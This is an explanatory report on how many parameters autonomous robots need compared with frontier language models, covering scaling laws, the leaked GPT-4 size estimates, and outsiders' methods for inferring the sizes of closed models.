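# How many parameters a machine needs to act on its own in the physical world, compared with large language models

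## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. Engineers usually state a network's size as its parameter count. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have from about a billion to trillions of parameters. OpenAI has never published the count for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but Erdil (2024) puts it at 1.8 trillion in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

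The forecasting question is how many parameters a machine would need to act in the physical world without human help, and whether that is more or fewer than GPT-4 and its successors have. The machine could be a car, a warehouse arm or a humanoid. The answer bears on what is holding robots back. If physical autonomy takes far fewer parameters than a frontier language model (one of the most capable of its day), the delay comes from something other than size, such as too little training data. If it takes far more, robots have to wait for affordable chips that can run such a large network inside a moving body.

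There is some evidence for the first reading. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated the training compute of robot models that had handled real objects. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. In August 2025 the leading robot models used about 1% as much as the frontier models in other domains. Many of them came from laboratories that also build the much larger models, so Epoch AI doubts that money or access explains the gap. It suspects scarce robot data and hardware constraints. Robot models do have far less data to train on. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that the company Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model, while language models train on trillions of tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text.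 The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) adds that small models already parse commands and identify objects well enough for robots, so these abilities are seldom the bottleneck.

None of this establishes how many parameters a robot needs. A working robot has enough parameters for the tasks it does, but a failing robot may not have too few, because missing data or a poor gripper could cause the same failure. Current model sizes also reflect the chips on board. According to SemiAnalysis, robot designers first work out what hardware the robot can carry and then build a model to fit. Epoch AI expects that if the data and hardware constraints eased, the unused compute could bring faster gains.

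### Total and active parameters

A dense network uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture of experts splits parts of the network into many blocks, called experts, and uses a small router to select a few of them for each token. Such a network therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token.

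One example is GLaM, a language model with 1.2 trillion parameters that Google researchers described in 2021. Each of its expert layers has 64 experts, and the router sends each token to two of them. The reported active count is about 97 billion parameters, or 8% of the total.

A dense robot model with 7 billion parameters is about 170 times smaller than GLaM by total parameters, but 14 times smaller by active parameters. The total determines how much memory the machine must have, since any expert may be needed for the next token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and therefore much of the delay and energy use. A claim that robots need "a hundredth of the parameters" of a language model can therefore be true by one count and badly wrong by the other.

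Smaller differences in how researchers count parameters matter less. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) left out the parameters that turn words into numbers, which other researchers include. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three possible readings of the model sizes in one influential study, but these differ by at most 15.2%, which is small compared with a factor of 14 or 170.

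### Why the count means little without the data

Parameters are one ingredient of a trained model, and data is another. A simple rule ties both to training compute. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training the network must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which costs roughly twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and Kaplan and colleagues arrived at the estimate that researchers still use:

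C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates a similar total, 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, for π0, the Physical Intelligence model trained on those 10,000 hours. Most of that compute probably went into training the existing model on which the company built π0.

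What such a budget buys is the subject of scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its parameters, data or training compute. The standard one for language models comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data, and it shrinks as D grows. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to the measured losses.

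Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper's plots and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With those constants one can compare three ways of spending the 4.2 × 10²² FLOP of the worked example:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
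|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2.08 |
| 19 billion | 370 billion | about 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2.07 |
| 70 billion | 100 billion | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.10 |

The largest model has ten times the parameters of the smallest but performs slightly worse because it was trained on a tenth as much text. The middle row is compute-optimal, meaning that its split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

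Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea on a large scale. Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. They advised doubling the training data whenever model size doubles, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most extra compute into size, and much of the field had followed them.

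Later work supports the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first printed implied about 70, at odds with their other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and their own fit gives about 20. Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes and found that the result withstood sizable errors. The formula is still in use, for example in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026). But the ratio applies to one family of models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examined networks that generate text by a different process and found that they do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and correspondingly fewer parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off outside language, though not necessarily at the same ratio.

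Developers also depart from the compute-optimal split on purpose, because it minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Erdil explains that once usage grew, laboratories had good reason to train smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal. Robot makers have the same reason and a stronger one, since the network may have to run on a chip inside the robot.

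For these reasons, a parameter count alone is a poor measure of ability. Lohn (2023) reaches the same conclusion in *Scaling AI* and prefers training compute. In robotics, for example, Epoch AI lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Cosmos family, adapted to control a robot arm, at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has the same number of parameters as the worked example but used more than thirty times the compute.

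### Three levels of autonomy

"Acting on its own" can mean folding one kind of napkin or running a household, and these may well require different numbers of parameters. This report therefore distinguishes three levels. At each level, success depends on how often the machine completes the task, how long it keeps this up and how much human help it gets. Most of the examples come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots could do early that year.

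The lowest level is a single skill, meaning the robot can do one task it was trained on, such as folding napkins, but need not handle others, such as folding shirts. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention, at about 60% of human speed. A reasonable standard for this level is about 99% success over at least a full working shift without human intervention.

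A bounded domain covers many situations within set limits. The main example is driving in mapped cities, where the car meets pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers in combinations nobody rehearsed but stays inside an area its operator chose and surveyed. Success here means completing well over 99% of trips safely over months of paid service, with people monitoring the fleet and helping only rarely. Rivière and Denain put delivery robots in the same category. These robots carry meals to paying customers in small zones of a few cities and occasionally get stuck in the road.

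Open-ended work means unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places, such as housework in a home the robot has never seen. Rivière and Denain suggest that a general-purpose robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market if it were priced at around $20,000. A fair test would measure whether a robot could maintain that reliability for weeks on tasks outside its training data, with no help beyond the instructions one would give a new cleaner. No robot in their survey came close to that standard. The best evidence came from a Physical Intelligence model that tidied bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, though it often failed at the first attempt.

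A robot's success rate on a whole task can be much lower than its success rate on each step, because every step has to succeed. If a robot places each object correctly 95% of the time, it will clear twenty objects from a bedroom floor without a mistake in only about 36% of attempts. At 99% per object, the figure rises to 82%.

Human help is also easy to overlook, so a useful robot can be less autonomous than its success rate implies. One cleaning robot in the survey worked eight-hour shifts for six months, but its maker acknowledged that people had steered it remotely through many of the unusual cases. A cooking robot grilled meat that a person had already cut. A warehouse robot unloaded containers by itself after an employee had brought it to the right spot.

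### Four designs

The simplest design is a small controller for one skill. The network takes in sensor readings, such as joint angles and camera images, and puts out motor commands many times a second. Developers train it from scratch, either on demonstrations (recorded examples of the task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot) or by trial and error, often in simulation. The controller doesn't need language or general knowledge, so it can be very small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2018 system for turning objects in a robot hand took 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about a hundred-thousandth of its estimate for GPT-4. However, the skill rarely carries over to a new task.

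A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Developers train that model further on demonstrations, or add a network to it, so that it outputs robot movements. The large pretrained part is the backbone, and the smaller part that turns its output into movements is the action head. A large backbone runs slowly, so many VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, each time the model runs. Developers hope that a backbone that can already recognise a mug will need fewer demonstrations to learn to pick one up. In support of this, Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a pretrained robot model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials.

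A world model predicts what will happen next if the robot takes a given action. To plan with one, the software proposes many candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each, picks the one whose outcome is closest to the goal, carries out its first part and starts again. Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet* advocates world models, arguing that ordinary internet video can teach a network how things move, which would reduce the need for demonstrations. It concedes that turning video prediction into real-time action is an unsolved engineering problem. This design adds another reason the parameter count can mislead, because the network may run dozens or hundreds of times before the robot moves once, which multiplies the computation.

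The last design pairs a slow language model with a fast controller. The language model reads the request, breaks it into steps and checks progress every few seconds, while a much smaller network controls the movements. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* quotes researchers who described the robot as the language model's "hands and eyes". The division of labour can vary. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models interfaces that ranged from high-level instructions to direct motor commands. Parameters are hardest to count in this design, because the language model can run in a distant data centre and be far larger than everything that runs on the robot. PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used an unchanged 540-billion-parameter language model to choose the robot's next skill. When Epoch AI estimates training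 compute, it includes any model whose parameters affect what the robot does. Applying the same rule to size puts PaLM-SayCan above 540 billion parameters, while counting only the networks that moved the arm would give a tiny fraction of that number.

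## What is known about the size of GPT-4 and later language models

OpenAI used to publish the size of its models. GPT-1, from 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Both were dense networks. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model to appear without a parameter count. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its technical report, citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models (quoted in Thompson, 2023).

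Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, did not accept those reasons and argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because competitors could copy it. OpenAI has never confirmed a parameter count for GPT-4. Its silence about the figures in circulation is not evidence for any of them, because a company that wants to hide a number has little reason to correct a wrong one.

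### Where the GPT-4 figures come from

The figure of 1 trillion comes from Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), published ten days after GPT-4's release. The article is about Musk's break with the company and gives the model's size in one sentence, without a source. Semafor spoke to eight people for the story as a whole, but retellings soon attributed the number to all eight. The Decoder, for example, reported that Semafor was citing eight anonymous sources for it. When asked, the reporter, Reed Albergotti, would not discuss where the figure came from or whether it was accurate. Semafor's good access is a reason to take the figure seriously, since it had broken the news of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and of GPT-4's arrival in Bing, but outsiders cannot check the number.

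In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, gave a different account on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that GPT-4 was an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part. That makes 1.76 trillion in total, the figure that news reports then printed. He also said the model performs "16 inferences", but did not explain what that meant. Hotz named no source, and moments earlier he had said that he knew only rough numbers about the model's weights and less about its training. The hosts later warned listeners that the GPT-4 discussion was mostly rumour.

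Other engineers found the account plausible. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, software that many laboratories use to build neural networks, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) took such reactions as a sign that the rumour was credible. They are weaker evidence than that, because Hotz and Chintala may have heard the same story from the same circle of people, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that it was true.

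Patel and Wong published the fullest account on 10 July 2023 through the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They said they had gathered it "from many sources", which they did not name. The free part of the article says only that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters and does not use all of them at once. The rest was for subscribers, but within a day a thread on Twitter had repeated the details, and Thompson preserved the text after its author deleted it. According to the thread, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and the router sends each token to two of them. Every token also uses about 55 billion shared parameters for attention, the step that relates each token to the others. A separate network processes images, and its parameters are not included in the 1.8 trillion.

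OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave a figure in a keynote speech in March 2024. He said OpenAI's latest leading model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript in *Think in Context*, but did not say how he knew. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) identified the model as GPT-4, and many readers have treated the remark as confirmation.

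Nvidia has also used a model of this size in its technical marketing. *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* explains how to run a "GPT 1.8T MoE" with 16 experts on 64 chips, and a second Nvidia post gives the speed of the company's GB200 system on the same model. Neither post attributes the model to OpenAI.

### How far the accounts agree

The size of a mixture of experts follows from four numbers. If S is the number of shared parameters, E the size of one expert, n the number of experts and k the number that run for each token, then

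total = S + nE

active = S + kE

By the leaked account's figures, the model has 55 + 16 × 111 = 1,831 billion parameters in total, of which 55 + 2 × 111 = 277 billion are active. The rounded figures in the thread are 1.8 trillion and 280 billion.

Hotz's version is harder to put into the formula because he did not say whether the eight parts share parameters or how many run at a time. The total is 1.76 trillion only if they share none. If each part of 220 billion includes the same 55 billion shared parameters as in the leaked account, the total falls to 55 billion + 8 × 165 billion = 1.375 trillion. The active count could be 220 billion if one part runs for each token, or as high as 440 billion if two run and share none.

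| Account | Date | Total parameters | Experts | Active parameters | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | March 2023 | 1 trillion | not given | not given | none for this figure |
| Hotz, on Latent Space | June 2023 | 1.76 trillion, by multiplication | 8 of 220 billion | not given; 220 to 440 billion if one or two run | none |
| Patel and Wong, as leaked | July 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | 16 of about 111 billion | about 280 billion | many unnamed sources |
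| Huang's keynote | March 2024 | about 1.8 trillion | not given | not given | none |
| NVIDIA's technical post | undated | 1.8 trillion | 16 | not given | none; OpenAI not named |

The Decoder wrote that the SemiAnalysis report confirmed most of what Hotz had said. The report confirmed the approximate total parameter count and the use of experts, but contradicted him on the number and size of the experts. Both accounts include the number 16, which Hotz gave as a count of "inferences" and Patel and Wong as a count of experts. This may be a coincidence, or one garbled rumour could have produced both versions.

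SemiAnalysis says it outlined OpenAI's approach in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out and five months before Hotz spoke, so its account of the basic design may be independent of his. Patel and Wong also gave an argument that does not depend on inside information. A dense model has to load every parameter from memory to generate each token, and they calculated that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could not run a dense trillion-parameter model fast enough for the quickest readers. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, so if GPT-4 is that large, it must leave most of its parameters unused for each token. This supports the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts but does not establish its total number of parameters.

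The leaked numbers are largely consistent with each other. According to the thread, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, using 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule C ≈ 6ND, with 280 billion active parameters and that many tokens, gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. About 25,000 A100 chips, the hardware described in the thread, could perform about that many operations in 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed. One figure is wrong. The work per token is listed as 560 trillion operations, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters makes 560 billion. The overall consistency rules out a careless invention, but it doesn't prove the account true, since an informed outsider could have started from two or three of the numbers and calculated the rest.

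Huang's speech fits the leak less well. He spoke of "several trillion" training tokens and a total of 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 to 5 × 10²⁵. The rule gives that total if all 1.8 trillion parameters process each of about 3 to 5 trillion tokens, but a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. Huang called the calculation "CEO math" and used it to show why customers need bigger chips. He may well have known the real size, since Nvidia supplies OpenAI. But the figure of 1.8 trillion had been public for eight months by then, so Nvidia could have picked this widely discussed design as a test case without inside knowledge. Its choice of 16 experts matches one of the rumours, but outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia was following that rumour or knew it to be right.

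OpenAI's chief executive and president may, however, have described a smaller version of GPT-4. Thompson quotes them, in June 2023, as saying they had compressed a research model until it could "basically end up running on one machine", but Thompson's wording leaves open which model they meant. According to the leaked account, GPT-4 runs on clusters of 128 chips. Even compressed very tightly, to half a byte per parameter, its 1.8 trillion parameters would take up 900 gigabytes, and a standard server with eight A100 chips had at most 640. So if they meant GPT-4, the version that customers used was smaller than the original. Chintala had speculated that OpenAI might have turned GPT-4 into a smaller, more efficient model since its release.

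GPT-4 probably had between 1 and 2 trillion parameters in total, and 1.8 trillion is the best single estimate. These figures rest on at most two or three separate lines of hearsay. The active count is less certain because only the leaked account gives one, but every reading of the two detailed versions puts it between 220 and 440 billion. On these estimates, GPT-4 had about ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but only about 1.3 to 2.5 times as many active ones. Hotz similarly described it as "a little bigger than GPT-3" with an eight-way mixture added.

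### Models whose size is public

The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters for download, so anyone can count them without relying on a leak. In December 2024 the best open-weight models were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and Erdil reports that both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks. If the leaked figures are right, Llama 3.3 has a quarter of GPT-4's active parameters and about 4% of its total. Meta had also released Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

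Open-weight models have since grown, mostly by adding experts. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion total parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used the model's internal features, which can be read only with access to its parameters. This access makes open-weight models especially useful for robotics experiments. The table below also includes two larger models, whose sizes still need checking against the developers' documentation.

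| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | disclosed |
| GLaM | 2021 | 1.2 trillion | about 97 billion | disclosed |
| Llama 3.3 | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | open weights |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion | open weights |
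| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | open weights |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | a fraction of the total | open weights; total as given by Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | unchecked |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | not established | unchecked |

If the figures for Mistral Large 4 are right, it uses under 5% of its parameters for each token, compared with 8% for GLaM and about 15% for GPT-4 in the leaked account. It would have close to the same total number of parameters as GPT-4, but would use far fewer for each token than GPT-3.

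### Claims about later closed models

Executives have said more about how model sizes are changing than about the sizes themselves. Soon after GPT-4's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the era of ever larger models was ending. He compared parameter counts to chip clock speeds, which manufacturers once competed on and buyers now ignore. But he still expected models to grow, probably doubling or tripling in size each year, according to an account of his remarks from mid-2023 that Thompson archived.

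If that had happened from a start of 1.8 trillion, the leading models at the end of 2024 would have had 6 to 12 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion at that time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, based mainly on prices and serving speeds. He said the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even double that figure is far below Altman's range. Altman's forecast was therefore probably much too high, even though he knew the size of OpenAI's models when he made it.

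Erdil expected the decline to reverse. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Nobody can fully check the first forecast, because the developers of the leading closed models have not disclosed their parameter counts.

Reports in April 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Opus at 5 trillion parameters and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion. Neither figure has been traced to someone in a position to know, so both are unverified, and the tenfold gap is no basis for comparing the two models. A developer knows its own model's parameter count, though it may round the number or choose between total and active parameters to suit its message, while a competitor or commentator is repeating hearsay or guessing.

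There appears to be no reliable public figure for the total or active parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose control of robots prompted the experiment by Yu and colleagues. The same seems to be true of the other leading closed models of late 2026.

### The range for "frontier scale"

A reasonable range for total parameters is 0.5 to 5 trillion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is near the bottom, and GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion, is near the middle on a logarithmic scale. The upper end is based only on the unverified claim about Claude Opus. The range for active parameters is about 50 to 450 billion, from the figure for Mistral Large 4 to the highest reading of Hotz's account. For comparisons that need a single reference point, the leaked GPT-4 figures of 1.8 trillion total and 280 billion active parameters are the most useful, though OpenAI has confirmed neither.

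A dense robot model with 7 billion parameters is about 260 times smaller than that reference point by total parameters and 40 times smaller by active parameters. Across the full range, it is 70 to 700 times smaller by total parameters and 7 to 64 times smaller by active parameters.

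## How outsiders estimate the size of a closed model

A developer can keep a model's parameter count secret, but anyone who pays for access can measure how fast it writes, see what each token costs, and test what it knows. Some programming interfaces, the channels through which other software sends requests to a model, also return numbers from inside the network. Outsiders have based size estimates on each of these. Speed and price depend heavily on active parameters, while factual knowledge depends mostly on total parameters, so two sound estimates of the same model can differ several-fold.

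### Serving speed and price

Patel and Wong's argument about GPT-4 relied on the time that chips need to read parameters from memory for each token. That time also limits how fast one user can receive text:

r ≤ M / (b × A)

Here r is the number of tokens per second, M is the number of bytes the chips can read per second, b is the number of bytes per parameter, and A is the number of active parameters.

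Suppose a server has eight chips that can each read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, roughly the specification of Nvidia's H200, for a total of 38.4 trillion. A dense model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 billion bytes. The server can read the whole model 192 times a second, so one user gets at most 192 tokens per second.

The same formula turns an observed speed into a ceiling on size. Erdil reports that OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second in late 2024. At 150, the server in the example allows at most 256 billion active parameters. But that ceiling depends on guesses about OpenAI's setup. It falls to 128 billion if each parameter takes two bytes and rises to 512 billion if each takes half a byte. Using sixteen chips instead of eight doubles each of these figures. Providers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large model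 to check in one pass, which raises the speed limit further. Slow service does not prove that a model is large, because a provider may accept lower speed to save money.

The saving comes from serving many users at once, because the server reads the parameters once to produce the next token of every user's reply. Erdil assumed that an H200 costs $3 an hour, so eight cost $24. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, the server must produce 2.4 million tokens an hour to cover that, or about 670 per second, which takes only seven users at 100 tokens per second each. If the server could maintain that speed for seventy users, the chips would cost about $1 per million tokens, and the other $9 would go to profit and other expenses. Outsiders know the price but not how many users share a server or how much profit the provider makes.

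Sharing also weakens the link between speed and active parameters. If a router picks two of 16 experts at random for each token, a batch of 10 tokens uses about 74% of the experts and a batch of 32 uses about 99%. A busy server therefore has to read nearly all the parameters at every step.

Erdil therefore estimated GPT-4o's size by comparing it with GPT-4. An internal Epoch AI model calculated which combinations of speed and price H200 chips could achieve with GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $30 for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, which ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second. GPT-4o was much cheaper and about twice as fast. Allowing for a plausible markup, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's reported size, or about 200 billion parameters.

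That total is based on the assumption that GPT-4o has the same proportions as GPT-4. An eighth of GPT-4's reported active parameters would be about 35 billion. If OpenAI gave GPT-4o more experts and used a smaller share of them for each token, the model could have a considerably larger total and still run at a similar speed.

The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens, and Erdil thought a very well optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. His estimate of 400 billion parameters is based partly on how little the model slowed down on very long inputs, but it also assumes that Anthropic charged well above cost. If the markup was small, the model could have been much larger.

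Both figures date from December 2024 and describe models that their makers have since replaced. They still matter as evidence that frontier models shrank after GPT-4. Besides the growth in usage, Erdil gave several reasons for this:

- Laboratories had learned to distil large models, which means training a small model to match the performance of a large one. He thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled.
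- They had switched from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, a change that could happen only once.
- Models had begun to write long chains of reasoning before answering. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, a speed of 100 tokens per second feels like 10, so a faster model is worth more.
- Laboratories were using models to produce training data, which let them spend more compute on training without making the trained model bigger.

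Erdil calculated that existing chips could probably serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million tokens, so hardware did not force the models to shrink. He doubted that many customers would pay that much when smaller models could improve their answers by reasoning for longer.

### Numbers from inside the network

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden width. In the last step, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

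An outsider can work out the width from this step. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, every list of 100,000 scores it can produce is a combination of the same 4,096 patterns. The outsider collects complete lists for different prompts until each new list is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent lists to get the width, which here is 4,096.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits two teams with showing this in 2024, one led by Carlini and the other by Finlayson. Commercial interfaces did not return complete lists of scores, but some let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token. The researchers could lower a token's score, measure how much the probability of the most likely token changed, and from that calculate the original probability of the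 token they had lowered. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave them a complete list. Most providers have since removed or restricted the feature, perhaps in response.

Width alone does not determine a model's total parameters. In a standard dense model, each layer has about 4d² parameters for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately, where d is the width. With L layers the total is approximately

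N ≈ 12 × L × d²

An outsider who knows only a model's width cannot determine its parameter count. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, close to the published 175 billion. Halving the number of layers at the same width would reduce the total to 87 billion. Keeping all 96 layers but replacing each feed-forward block with 16 experts of the same size would raise it to 1.9 trillion, of which about 290 billion would be active if each token used two experts.

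Ellis and colleagues therefore also tried to estimate depth. Their method, NightVision, needs only the probability of the token the model chose and the time the model takes to start replying. It feeds the model odd strings of symbols, such as emoji and Braille, after which almost any token might come next. Sampling thousands of replies to each prompt builds up partial lists of scores, which reveal the width. The delay before the first token grows with prompt length in a way that depends on both width and depth, so once the width is known, the timings give an estimate of the number of layers and the total size.

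On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average when the width estimate was accurate. On a busy commercial service, queues and network delays would probably make the timings less reliable. Ellis and colleagues found that the method takes more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost about $2 million at GPT-4o's old price of $10 per million tokens.

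### Factual recall

Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the founding date of a small town in Maine cannot be worked out, so a model has to store it. In earlier experiments, language models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so each founding date uses the capacity of at least two to five parameters. A model that can recall more obscure facts than another therefore probably has more parameters.

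In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used this idea to estimate the size of closed models. The test began with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. Li put the questions to six models of increasing size and sorted each question by the smallest model that answered it correctly. The questions that none of the six could answer form the hardest tier. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

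Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to the results:

S = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three.

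To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves the formula for N:

N = 10^((S − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 10^(0.584 / 0.159) = 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4.7 trillion. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from about 1.5 to 15 trillion.

Because the score appears in an exponent, one extra percentage point raises the estimate by 16%, and five points double it. GPT-5.5's estimated size is also far above that of the largest open model in the fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Very few of the other open models reach 1 trillion, so the fitted line is least certain at the sizes of frontier models. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size is known, the formula gave about a tenth of the true figure when the model answered without reasoning first.

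The first version of the paper, based on tests in April 2026, gave a much higher estimate for GPT-5.5 of 9.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. That version deducted a full point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, so a model that guessed wildly could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the text, such scores stayed negative, but an independent check, which Li acknowledges in the revision, found that the published results had raised them to zero.

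This mattered because small models guess wrongly more often than large ones. Raising their negative scores to zero makes them look more knowledgeable, which flattens the fitted line. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a much larger model. The revised paper reports how the estimate for GPT-5.5 changes with the scoring rules:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Estimate with negative scores raised to zero | Estimate with negative scores kept | Variation explained by size, raised / kept |
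|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 91% / 91% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 94% / 91% |
| 1 | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 93% / 83% |
| 2 | 4.4 trillion | 0.97 trillion | 92% / 72% |

The same answers from the same model can thus yield estimates from 1 to 5 trillion parameters. The low estimates are not obviously better, since they come from lines that fit the open models less well. Even with the original rules, the revision gives 4.9 trillion, about half the first figure. Between the two versions, Li fixed defects in the questions and added models to the fit. Some questions had been impossible to answer, such as when "Putnam" was founded, since several places have that name.

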